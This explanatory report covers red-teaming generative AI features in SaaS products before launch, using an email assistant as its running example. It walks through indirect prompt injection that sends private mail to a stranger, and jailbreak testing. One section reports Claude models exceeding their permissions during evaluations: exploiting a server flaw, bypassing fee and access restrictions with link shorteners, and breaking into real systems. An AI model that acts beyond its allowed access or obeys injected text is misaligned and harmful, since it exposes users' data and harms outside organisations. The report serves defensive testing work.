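# Red-teaming generative AI features in SaaS products before launch

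## What is tested before launch, and by whom

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that a vendor runs on its own servers and customers use by subscription. Vendors sell email, accounting and customer-record systems this way, and many of these products now contain a generative AI feature, which uses a model to produce text, images, code or actions. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and generates text in reply to text.

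Red-teaming means trying to find and fix a generative AI feature's weaknesses by deliberately making it fail or cause harm. The people or firms who do this are called testers. A finding is one weakness they have recorded, with the evidence for it and its likely consequence. Vendors rarely fix everything before launch, and the risk they knowingly accept is called residual risk.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game the Prussian army played in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used red for the Soviet Union in simulations for the US government. The US National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s, when its evaluators began imitating attackers against classified systems.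 AI developers adopted it late, and according to the same paper, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

Most of this work concerned models. Products have had less attention, although products are what customers use.

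### The parts of an AI feature

Take an assistant inside a subscription email service. A user clicks a button and the assistant summarises the morning's messages.

In a feature that summarizes email, ordinary software first checks who the user is, works out which mailbox that person may open, and fetches the messages. This is a simple case of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the product fetches documents and gives them to the model to answer from. The software then joins the messages to the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), which might tell the model to keep summaries short and leave out passwords. The model receives all of this as text, and it may follow a sentence in somebody's email as if it were an instruction from the vendor. Filters check for prohibited content in the input, the output, or both. Ordinary software then displays the summary.

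Some vendors also give the model tools that let it take actions, such as sending a reply or changing a calendar entry. A model with such tools is called an agent.

The model often belongs to another company. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) lists five arrangements. A company may build its own LLM, further train one supplied by another organisation, use an open-source one with or without further training, or use an application programming interface (API) to call a model that someone else runs. A vendor that rents a model over an API usually cannot retrain it, so it has to make most fixes by rewriting the instructions, adjusting the filters, restricting what the software fetches or removing tools.

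*Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a buyer's guide from the software-security body OWASP, classes chatbots and RAG applications as simple systems and tool-using agents as advanced ones. The summariser starts out simple and becomes advanced once it can send mail. Most company deployments were still simple in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. Still, 30% of the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases that Microsoft assessed between July 2025 and June 2026 involved agents, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

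### Four ways the assistant can fail

An assistant can do damage without being attacked, by giving harmful or false output to an ordinary user. For example, it may report that a client accepted an offer she turned down, and the user may act on that. Salesforce, which sells customer-record software, covers this problem at length in *AI Red Teaming* because most people who use its products are authenticated customers with no wish to break anything. In one of its examples, a typing error in a company's name brings back a misleading answer. In another, a user asks for likely buyers of sneakers, and the model guesses at the buyers' age or gender.

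In deliberate misuse, the user wants the bad result. For example, someone with a valid account might try to get the assistant to write fraudulent messages in a colleague's style. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do something its safety training should make it refuse.

An email assistant also reads text from strangers, since anybody can write to the user. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the product's. Indirect prompt injection hides that input in material the model reads, such as an email or web page. It can work without any mistake by the user, who may not notice it. A survey of red-teaming tools from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes nearly the same case, in which a company assistant can read and send email and has access to private data, and attackers use hidden instructions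 to have the data sent to them.

The remaining failure is disclosure of one customer's data to another. A SaaS vendor serves many customers from shared systems, so if the code retrieves emails from the wrong mailbox, a summary can contain another customer's emails even when the model has summarised its input accurately.

### Testing the model and testing the product

If the company that built the model has tested it at length, the email vendor can learn something about jailbreaks from the results. The vendor can learn less about hidden instructions, because the harm depends on what the assistant can reach and do, and nothing about disclosure between customers, because the model on its own has no mailboxes. The Japan AI Safety Institute concludes that a well-tested, secure model run by an outside company does not guarantee a secure system, so testers should attack the system as a whole.

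The same weakness can also have different consequences in different products. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of models making things up. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may process the wrong refund. A high rank on a public leaderboard therefore does not show that a model is fit for a particular use, since the model may still fail once a vendor adds specialised data, filters and retrieval.

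When an AI feature can use tools, testers have to check its actions as well as its text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between red teams for language models, which look for a prompt that elicits harmful text, and red teams for agents, which look for a sequence of inputs, perhaps spread over several sessions, that elicits a harmful action. A tester who read only the email assistant's summaries could miss a message it had sent, so somebody also has to check the outbox and compare what the assistant did with what it reported doing.

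A test of the model alone can also make a product look worse than it is. Microsoft reports that it first tested MAI-Image-1, an image generator, without external safeguards, and that adversarial prompts produced a limited set of harmful images. The team then switched on filters for prompts and images, found that the cases still getting through were mostly mild or ambiguous, and added more detectors. It also made the filters stricter about pictures of children, which blocked some harmless requests, a problem that testing the model alone could not have revealed. Microsoft gives no failure rates for these steps, so its account is better evidence of how the layers interact than of how much each one helped.

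Tests of the model itself are still useful. The Singapore AI Safety Institute accepts public benchmarks as a starting point and recommends testing components separately once the whole system has failed. If data leaks, for example, engineers need to know whether it escaped through a tool or in the final output to decide what to repair. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) likewise lists the model as one of four areas to examine, along with the implementation, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour as it runs.

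### How red-teaming differs from other checks

CSET describes red-teaming as an interactive, iterative process in which testers try something, watch what happens and adapt. They work from a threat model, which describes the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the circumstances in which those might matter. The survey compares this to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it may give them lockpicks, and if it fears a confidence trick, it may give them personnel files. If the vault withstands the lockpicks, the bank still knows little about whether someone could talk an employee into opening it.

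A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. For the email assistant, it might consist of a thousand prepared messages, some carrying hidden instructions, and be used to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the tester's stated goal. The vendor can rerun the benchmark on every version, but it cannot follow up on an odd response as a human tester would.

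In practice, red-teaming and benchmarking often overlap. Of the 23 resources that CSET examined, 18 could run tests directly against a target. Most of these sent prepared prompts through a fixed process, and over half included an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs. A firm that only runs such a tool has done something close to benchmarking, even if it calls the service red-teaming. Help Net Security reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a provider can test how a real system behaves or only has a packaged set of jailbreak prompts.

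Penetration testing is the older practice of trying, with permission, to break into computer systems. A penetration tester might look for a way into another customer's mailbox through the login system, while a red-teamer might look for that customer's messages in the assistant's summaries. Both could find the same faulty permission check. In *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa argue that AI red-teaming belongs within AI testing, which belongs within software testing. A vendor with a competent security team can therefore already do much of this work. But a conventional penetration test would not normally check whether the assistant's summaries are accurate.

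Bug bounties pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Salesforce finds them most useful after launch, for catching harms that earlier testing missed. A process audit examines policies, records and responsibilities, so an auditor could confirm that the email vendor has a sound red-teaming procedure without sending the assistant a hostile message. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists auditing, certification, benchmarking and red-teaming as separate tools for judging whether an AI system deserves trust.

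### Who does the testing

Dias also separates assessors by their relation to the company: its own staff, professionals under contract to it, and independent organisations.

Large vendors have in-house red teams. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission describes a central AI Red Team that tests the company's highest-risk systems before deployment. The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, while nearly 2,500 releases were assessed in the year to June 2026. Although the periods differ, most features probably had no red-team operation, so product teams and automated measurement have to cover the rest. At Salesforce, employees from outside the product team also take part in red-teaming, some of them in hackathons where a large group attacks a model for a set time.

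In-house staff know the product, but they may want it to ship. The Japan AI Safety Institute accepts them as testers only if the people who plan and conduct the attacks are independent of the manager responsible for the system. That manager still supplies the technical information and the test environment, and later organises the fixes.

A third-party assessment usually means testing by a hired organisation that neither built nor deploys the product. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI application into use, which may be the vendor or a customer that turns the assistant on for its employees. Microsoft worked with ten firms with general AI risk and red-teaming expertise over the year its report covers. Salesforce hired outside experts to attack a coding product and a research model, reasoning that they might approach both in ways its own people would not. Outside testers under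 contract can receive design documents and special access, but they depend on the client for that access, the scope of the work and their fee.

Uninvited researchers choose their own targets and have no obligations to the vendor. They can usually see only what customers see, and only after release, so they contribute little before launch. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "third-party" for this kind of independent evaluation, but vendors may use the term differently in their announcements, so the meaning is worth checking. Their survey of 12 channels for reporting AI flaws found only three that let the reporter stay anonymous, and many of the researchers they spoke to did not know what channels existed.

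### Where testing falls in a release

The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the red team to analyse risks from the planning phase, because weaknesses found late mean rework. For the email assistant, an early question would be whether a summariser needs the power to send mail. If it lacks that power, a hidden instruction can still distort a summary but cannot make the assistant email the mailbox's contents to a stranger. Majumdar and colleagues would start earlier, by asking whether the problem calls for AI at all, and they object that companies who test only what they have already built miss the original purpose of red-teaming. They are right that some mistakes are easiest to correct before anything is built, but testers need running software to establish how a model will respond to a particular email.

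Testers usually get access to the feature in a staging environment, a copy of the product that resembles the live one. The Singapore AI Safety Institute advises testers to use the system as users would, with the same tools, filters and memory, while keeping it isolated from live services. For example, a vendor testing an email assistant could create two fictitious customers with invented mailboxes and check whether any information passes from one to the other. If the assistant's sending tool is switched off in the staging copy, the test leaves out the most serious thing the assistant could do.

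The next step is a limited beta with real users and data. Microsoft offered Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. In between, the team collected feedback and checked that its safeguards worked as intended. Microsoft followed a similar order with Browse with Copilot, which performs tasks on the web. The team red-teamed realistic attacks, added safeguards and then launched a preview. "Before launch" can therefore mean before any customer has the feature or only before all of them do, in which case beta customers can be using it while its safeguards are still being checked.

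The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends repeating red-teaming periodically after release, and also after changes such as those to the system prompt, security measures or model parameters. A vendor that rents its model has another reason to retest, because the supplier may replace the model while the vendor's own code stays the same. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests keeping pre-launch tests as a regression set, which the vendor can rerun after each change to check whether an old failure has returned.

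## How published guidance says an assessment should be run

Several organisations have published advice on running such an assessment, almost all of it voluntary. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* covers an engagement from scoping to retest. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is a similar manual for developers, testers and compliance staff. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, describes emerging good practice but sets no requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers red-teaming in its risk profile for generative AI, and OWASP treats NIST's documents as the ultimate reference on scope.

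Published guides broadly agree on the order of work. Ofcom describes four steps: set up a team and its objectives, write attacks and try them, analyse the outputs, and act on the findings. OWASP lists eleven steps, seven of which come after the attacks, so a vendor that budgets only for the attacks leaves out most of them. Those seven include a debrief, a decision on each risk, a review of how well the tests worked, and a retest after engineers make their fixes.

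### Choosing the tester

In a passage that OWASP quotes, NIST says the quality of a red team's results is related to its members' background and expertise, and recommends people who know the field where customers will use the product. IMDA distinguishes between domain experts (such as doctors or lawyers), AI specialists who know the common attack techniques, and the product's intended users. An adversarial test calls for more AI specialists, while an open-ended search for surprises may need a mixture. If law firms will buy the email assistant, a lawyer on the team may notice an error that a security engineer could easily miss, such as a summary that turns a conditional offer into an acceptance.

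The language of the test prompts also matters. OWASP describes a test of a carmaker's Japanese chatbot in which the testers asked, in both Japanese and English, about the legal blood alcohol limit. When they asked in English, the chatbot wrongly answered from the laws of English-speaking countries. The testers didn't need to attack the chatbot to find this error, but they did have to think of asking in English.

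OWASP's criteria for evaluating outside red-teaming providers before hiring them, which Help Net Security summarised in February 2026, include a list of warning signs. A major one is a provider that passes off a stock library of jailbreaks as original work. OWASP calls such services "jailbreak-only" offerings and considers them superficial.

Stock jailbreaks take little effort to run and show whether known attacks still work on the model. They test only the model's refusals, so an assistant that refuses every prompt on the list could still send the contents of an inbox to a stranger.

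Other warning signs, according to Help Net Security, are promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and severity scores that the provider cannot explain or reproduce. Better providers can repeat a multi-turn attack and write product-specific tests that find something new. They also have people check the most serious findings and can explain what a technical failure would mean for the business.

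The provider will handle sensitive material, so buyers should ask how long it keeps prompts and outputs, who can see them, and whether other model companies receive customer data. The last question is easy to overlook, but a tester who uses another company's LLM to score the email assistant's summaries is sending that company the summaries.

For agents, according to Help Net Security, the provider also needs the skills to test whether an attacker can tamper with the requests an agent sends to its tools, or manipulate an ordinary user's agent into calling a tool reserved for administrators. If several agents work together, the provider should check whether one can contaminate another through the messages they exchange. It should test an agent with memory across sessions, because an instruction planted in one session may take effect in a later one.

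The criteria also call for different measurements, such as how often the agent misuses a tool or makes an unsafe call. Providers should keep logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack and run destructive actions in a sandbox, a closed environment where they cannot affect real systems.

### Agreeing the scope and the rules

IMDA organises its Starter Kit around five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision-making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the four risks covered in the 2025 draft, and IMDA added bias in version 1.0, published in January 2026. A vendor starts from how customers will use the product, identifies which risks apply, and decides which are serious enough to test at length.

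CREX, a startup whose platform turns hotels' invoices and electricity bills into emissions reports, did this with guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte. It put inaccurate figures first, because they would undermine the reports' credibility. It also listed attempts to make the system report zero emissions, and leaks of customers' data. The email vendor would probably put leaks first. Bias would matter little if its assistant only wrote summaries, but much more if a recruiter used it to rank job applicants.

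The common shortcut of treating internal applications as lower risk would mislead the email vendor. In an example about a medical chatbot, IMDA treats data leakage and adversarial prompts as lesser concerns because the chatbot is for internal use, and OWASP likewise suggests that internal applications might be less risky than public ones. But anyone outside a company can send text to its internal email assistant, so it is safer to judge risk by who can get text to the model than by who can log in.

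According to OWASP, NIST advises deciding which phase of the product's life the exercise covers, whether the risk lies in the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem, and where the risk comes from. Ofcom asks firms to define the harm clearly. In its example of a chatbot that children might use, the company first studies past incidents and consults civil society groups about how children come across pornography online, and only then writes prompts.

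The vendor and the tester then write down the rules. OWASP wants these to cover the systems and types of test in scope, anything testers must leave alone, the tools they may use, how they handle data, and emergency procedures. For the email assistant, the rules might confine testers to fictitious customers and tell them to stop and phone the vendor if a real customer's message appears. OWASP also wants a clear way to get critical findings to senior managers promptly, and suggests this may be the most important test of a mature red-teaming organisation.

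The law limits what testers can try. Ofcom noted in 2024 that possessing or making child sexual abuse material was a crime in the UK, so firms could not test directly whether a model would produce it without risking prosecution. Lawful tests can still expose testers to distressing material, and IMDA suggests limiting how long they spend with it and setting up support for them.

IMDA also wants the vendor to set a pass mark for each risk before testing starts, so that nobody can move it after seeing the results. Some marks are absolute. IMDA accepts no failures on benchmark prompts for illegal content, such as terrorist material. Where there is no absolute mark, the vendor can require the product to do at least as well as its own previous version, a competing product, the underlying model, or the people who used to do the job.

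Litmus, a testing service that Singapore's government technology agency built for other agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. It offers 1,600 prompts, so an agency that ran them all could pass with 80 unsafe answers. However, IMDA notes that even one failure on a high-stakes matter would require investigation. An email vendor might tolerate five clumsy summaries in a hundred, but it should not tolerate even one disclosure of another customer's mail.

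### What testers can learn at each level of access

IMDA calls it output testing when a tester judges a product only by its outputs, with every safeguard in place. This is close to what a customer or an attacker would experience. If a summary names a client the user has never dealt with, a tester with only a user account can establish that this happens and how much effort it takes to trigger, but not whether the model invented the client or the software fetched somebody else's email.

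A tester who can read the system instructions can rule out some explanations for a failure. IMDA recommends checking whether the instructions explicitly prohibit the unwanted behaviour, and a missing rule is easy to add. The tester can also save time by targeting rules that look weak, but the results are then a poorer guide to how quickly an outsider would succeed, unless the outsider can get the product to reveal its instructions. OWASP lists that kind of disclosure as something to test.

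Internal traces can usually settle the question because they record what the software fetched, how the filters scored it and which tools the model called. If the trace for the odd summary contains a message from another mailbox, the permission check failed. Otherwise, the model probably made the client up.

Traces can also expose faults behind correct answers. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly despite retrieving irrelevant documents. The same fault could make its next answer wrong. When a hostile email gets past a filter, engineers can use the trace to check whether the filter missed it entirely or scored it just below the cut-off. If the score was just below, they may only need to lower the cut-off, though this would block more harmless email. They can also run the product with one component switched off to see what that component contributes.

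For a system deeply embedded in a company's processes, OWASP advises that testing with some inside knowledge, or on the assumption that an attacker has already got in, may yield more than testing from outside. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* warns that a test can give the client a false sense of security if the team's tools and methods do not match what the client most needs to protect, which is a reason to choose the approach early. The email vendor has good reason to give testers both a user account and access to the traces. With the account, testers can show that an attack succeeds against the product as sold, and the traces then help engineers find what to repair.

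### OWASP's four layers, applied to the email assistant

OWASP divides the testing into four phases and expects a team to spread them over the product's development. It offers checklists for each phase, which it describes as concise lists of techniques rather than detailed methods.

At the model layer, testers examine the LLM on its own for bias, toxic output and resistance to attack. They also ask where it came from and whether anyone could have tampered with it. The email vendor can send sample messages directly to a rented model, without the rest of the product, and see whether the model follows instructions inside them. The vendor has to rely on the supplier for most information about the model's training data and internals. Parts of the checklist, such as inferring details of the model's architecture, matter mainly to companies worried about theft of a model they trained themselves.

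The implementation layer covers what the vendor has put around the model to control it, including system instructions, filters and retrieved documents. At this layer, testers would check whether the assistant summarises a hostile email or follows the instructions in it. IMDA recommends testing this with ordinary requests, because victims of indirect prompt injection are using the assistant normally. Testers would also try the filters in several languages and ask the assistant about confidential messages that the user has no right to open.

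The next layer is the system layer, which covers the servers, connections to other services, third-party software libraries and the ways a model's output can trigger other actions. For the email assistant, a tester might ask whether the mail server checks permissions itself or carries out whatever the assistant requests, and whether a flood of long messages could run up the vendor's bill for the model, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet". Testers also check whether the vendor's monitoring detects any of this. OWASP puts access controls on the checklists for both the implementation and system layers, so running a permission test matters more than deciding which layer it belongs to.

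At the runtime layer, testers examine what people and other software do with the output. A user who trusts the summaries may approve a reply without opening the original message, and a mistaken date may pass from a summary into a calendar and then into a colleague's travel booking. OWASP wants testers to look for this kind of over-reliance. For agents, it also wants testers to check that the product leaves decisions to a human where it should, and that somebody can trace each action to the input that caused it.

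Automated tools help mostly at the model layer. OWASP warns that a model can pass most of a tool's tests without being secure, or fail them without being insecure if the tests suit a different kind of model. Findings about the model are still useful later, because testers can try the same attacks on the finished product to see which ones the other layers stop. Some tests don't need the model. For example, giving abusive text directly to a filter for abusive language may be quicker than getting the model to write some.

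IMDA's advice is narrower. IMDA uses "red-teaming" to mean probing the content an application produces, including with harmless but confusing questions, and leaves the wider security of the system to cybersecurity specialists. It says its advice on indirect prompt injection is meant to inform security testing, not replace it. An email vendor that followed only the Starter Kit could test its summaries thoroughly but barely test the system layer.

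### Keeping agents away from real systems

Agents complicate an assessment because they can do real damage while being tested. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases involving the company's model, Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

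Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Outsiders can do little to check that judgement because the company withheld the organisations' names and some details to protect their systems. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

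Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than those it disclosed in July and September, in which models under test broke into real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the break-ins to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner built the evaluations in which all four cases arose.

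An email vendor is unlikely to test anything so aggressive, but it could make the same mistake. Telling the assistant that its correspondents are fictitious does not stop a message from reaching a real address. The vendor has to prevent that through network and account restrictions. It could connect the assistant to a test mail server that records every message and delivers none, and give the assistant passwords that work nowhere else. Testers could then leave the sending tool on and watch how the assistant uses it. If an outside firm builds the environment, the vendor should check for itself that the connections are closed, since Anthropic and its partner evidently had different understandings of whether theirs were.

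Even a careful test set-up can have gaps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that watches for a model aggressively probing the test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent evaluations. In those run inside its sandbox tooling, it found no model that had broken out to reach forbidden resources, but it did find that models had used misconfigurations. None of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

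Isolating the test makes it somewhat less realistic. Ofcom lists this among the limits of red-teaming, because results from a controlled environment do not always match what happens after release. An assistant that works with live websites may encounter things that no copy of those sites contains. If the assistant can send mail or change records, isolation still seems worth the lost realism before launch, and the vendor can use a limited beta to look for problems the sandbox missed.

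### Scoring the results

A model can give different answers to the same input, so a single attempt proves little. OWASP recommends repeating each attack, and gives 15 attempts as an example. If an attack works one time in twenty and attempts are independent, 15 attempts have about a 54% chance of revealing it, compared with 5% for a single attempt.

The number of different test cases matters for a similar reason. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Suppose the email assistant mishandles 1% of messages of a certain kind. A random set of 50 such messages has about a 40% chance of producing at least one failure, and a set of 200 has about an 87% chance. A clean result on the smaller set would be weak evidence that the assistant is safe.

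For rarer failures, IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk, which is too few. If the prompts are independent, 10,000 of them have only about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. This correction strengthens IMDA's conclusion that brute force is often impractical for rare failures and that red-teamers should actively look for them.

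IMDA describes attack success rate as one of the most common measures for adversarial tests. It counts each attempt as a success or a failure, so it doesn't capture partial successes. IMDA also recommends measuring how often the product refuses requests and how well it does its ordinary job, both during an attack and without one. An email assistant that declined to summarise any message containing the word "password" might have a low attack success rate but frustrate customers.

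Somebody also has to decide which responses count as failures. An LLM judge can do this at scale, but IMDA warns that judges can be inconsistent from one run to the next and can favour longer answers. It advises having people check a sample of the verdicts, particularly where the harm is a matter of opinion. When a product scores very badly, this check may show that the judge scored it wrongly.

IMDA wants vendors to read the failures and break down the scores by type of attack or data even when a product passes, because a product with 99% accuracy may pass even though the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous. A vendor may raise the pass mark if the failures are worse than expected, or lower it if other safeguards make them harmless. It should record the evidence for any change, so that it doesn't lower the mark just to let the product pass.

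### Retesting after fixes

Once engineers have made their changes, testers repeat the attacks. IMDA warns that changing the system instructions can fix one kind of failure and cause another elsewhere, so it recommends rerunning the full test set, not only the cases that failed. OWASP's technique of slightly varying a prompt's wording helps here, because a fix may block only the exact sentence in the tester's report. OWASP also asks the team to review its own methods, since a test that missed something may need fixing too.

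IMDA recommends matching the amount of retesting after launch to the reason for it. A scheduled review may need only a small sample of the original tests, while a significant change to the product calls for repeating them. If user complaints reveal topics that nobody had thought to cover, the vendor should add tests for them.

Ofcom advises firms to reserve the option of abandoning a launch if the weaknesses are excessive. That option will be hard to use if the vendor schedules the retest for the day before launch.

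### The proposed international standard

In 2024 Ofcom found that the industry had no standards for red-teaming, which made it hard for evaluators to know what good work looks like. The proposed standard ISO/IEC 42119-8 may eventually provide them for generative AI. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint press release from EnterpriseSG and IMDA, announced the proposal in April. The standard would cover benchmarking and red-teaming and build on the Starter Kit, and its backers hope it will make results easier to reproduce and compare.

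The German standards body DIN gives a start date of 12 September 2025 in its entry for the project, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. ISO lists it as an approved work item at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, and notes that a working group has prepared a draft. The document is still far from publication, so vendors cannot yet claim to follow it. A companion document on red-teaming all kinds of AI systems reached the same stage in April 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a listing from Serbia's standards body, ISS.

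*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a proposal that the British standards body BSI put out for comment, covers only systems that take in text and return text. Its red-teaming is limited to attacks made through prompts, which excludes methods such as corrupting a model's training data. It also avoids setting figures such as a minimum number of prompts. That makes sense for products as different as a medical chatbot and an email summariser, but it is hard to reconcile with the aim of comparable results, because one tester could presumably use 50 prompts and another 5,000 and both could meet the specification.

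The largest gap in the guidance is on agents. IMDA leaves them to future versions of the Starter Kit. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists a separate Singaporean framework for agents, updated in May 2026, but it is more about deploying them responsibly than about how to attack them before launch. Once the email assistant can send mail, its vendor will probably get more practical help from OWASP's guide and provider criteria than from the other documents.

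NIST, OWASP, IMDA and Ofcom agree that a vendor should decide what it is worried about before the attacks begin. OWASP, IMDA and Ofcom also treat red-teaming as one method among several. IMDA consulted more than 60 companies and drew on tests by over 30, while Ofcom interviewed experts, spoke to firms with experience of red-teaming and took part in exercises itself. These are sensible ways to find out what experienced people believe works, but they do not show whether a vendor that follows the advice harms fewer customers. That would require a comparison with similar products that vendors had tested differently or not at all.

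## What Microsoft and Salesforce have reported from testing their products

Microsoft and Salesforce have both described some of their red-teaming assessments, including what testers tried, what failed and what engineers changed afterwards.

### Microsoft's first 100 products

Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018, published a white paper on its work in January 2025. Microsoft says the team had conducted more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* lists the products as 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. A plugin connects a model to other software, and "copilot" is Microsoft's name for an AI assistant. About three-quarters of the products were more than a bare model, so the white paper is useful to SaaS vendors.

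The earliest operations date from 2021, but much of the work was probably recent, as Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that the team carried out 67 operations in 2024 alone. The team works independently of the product teams and concentrates on the highest-risk systems, so the 100 products are not a typical sample. Their flaws show what can go wrong but are a poor guide to how often an ordinary email summariser would fail.

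### Five headings for every attack

The team records each attack under the same headings. The system is the whole model or application under test, and the actor is the person the tester imitates. Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, and techniques are the methods used at each stage. The weakness is whatever in the system makes the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that follows.

The email assistant's failures fit this scheme:

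| Heading | Hidden instruction in an email | Client's reply misreported |
|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that can read and send mail | Assistant that summarises mail |
| Actor | A stranger who knows the user's address | The user, who means no harm |
| Tactics and techniques | Getting text to the model by email; indirect prompt injection | None, because the user only asks for a summary |
| Weakness | The model obeys text in messages, and the software lets it send mail without approval | The model turns a refusal into an acceptance |
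| Impact | The stranger receives private mail | The user starts work on a deal that does not exist |

Testers can use the same form for attacks and for problems that honest users run into by accident, because the actor does not have to be hostile. The form also separates the weakness from its impact, which helps testers choose a repair. The hidden instruction works because the model follows instructions it finds in messages and the software sends things without the user's approval. A vendor that rents its model may be unable to fix the first weakness, but it can still make the software require approval before sending anything.

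Although impact comes last in the scheme, Microsoft's team recommends starting there and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The email vendor might begin with "a stranger receives private mail", then examine everything that could lead to it, including the sending tool, links in summaries and the permission checks.

### A distressed user, a biased image generator and an old video component

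In one of the white paper's cases, testers posed as a user in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. They recorded the weakness as inadequate safety training and the impact as possible harm to the user's mental health. The case shows why testers need more than hostile prompts, since someone who is grieving or thinking about self-harm isn't trying to make the chatbot fail. Microsoft published no failure rate, so readers can't tell how well the chatbot did.

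Judging such conversations is also hard to automate, because a reply may contain no prohibited words and still be a terrible thing to tell that person at that moment. The team considers human emotional intelligence essential for this work. More recently, Microsoft brought in over 250 licensed clinicians from more than two dozen countries, along with members of the public, to assess Copilot Health, a feature that answers health questions. The company also adopted a policy on emotionally sensitive interactions, which requires extra safeguards for young people.

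Another case tested what an ordinary user might get from an image generator. The testers wrote prompts that described people without giving their gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss, and ran each prompt 50 times to see which genders appeared in the images. They recorded the weakness as model bias and the impact as images that could reinforce stereotypes. Microsoft did not publish how often each gender appeared.

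The repetition matters because a single picture of a male boss doesn't prove that a model stereotypes. If a model drew male and female bosses equally often, about 97% of sets of 50 images would contain between 18 and 32 men, so a set with 48 men would be strong evidence of a stereotype. However, a model that drew men 60% of the time would still fall within that range in about three-quarters of sets, so 50 runs can easily miss a milder bias. Someone also has to decide what the right proportion is, because statistics cannot determine it.

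The remaining case involved a conventional security flaw in a video-processing application that used generative AI. The application relied on an outdated video component that allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests on the attacker's behalf. Someone who uploaded a malicious video might have reached internal systems and gained extra privileges. Engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

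Testers who only typed prompts would have missed this. The email assistant could have the same problem if it used an old library to open attachments, no matter how well its model resisted hidden instructions. Such flaws are also becoming more urgent to fix. In 2026, Salesforce's *Frontier AI Changed the Rules of Cyberattacks. Here's How We're Protecting You* reported that attackers now exploit vulnerabilities within hours of their discovery, down from several weeks in the past. Salesforce now has frontier AI models search its platform for vulnerabilities continuously instead of waiting for quarterly penetration tests, but it has not published how many they found.

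### Simple attacks

Microsoft's team found that simple methods, such as prompts written by hand, often work as well as the gradient-based attacks used in much academic work. Gradients are calculations that show how to change an input to push a model towards a chosen output. Using them takes a lot of computing power and usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial products don't offer.

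One model that accepted both text and images was easier to manipulate with instructions placed in an image than with typed requests. In another operation, the team obtained private user data with hand-written prompt injections that exploited how the parts of the system worked together. The testers needed an understanding of the product more than advanced mathematics.

"Often" here is the judgement of experienced testers, because the white paper does not compare the success rates of simple and sophisticated attacks against the same products. The judgement is plausible, and it suggests that the email vendor's testers can start with simple attacks and, if those fail, move on to sophisticated ones.

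### What PyRIT automates

In February 2024, Microsoft released PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), open-source software for red-teaming generative AI. A tester supplies a target, an objective and some starting prompts. PyRIT can rewrite the prompts, send them to the target and use another model to continue the conversation over many turns. It can then score the replies and store the results. This lets one tester try far more variations than they could type, and repeat each one enough times to estimate how often it works.

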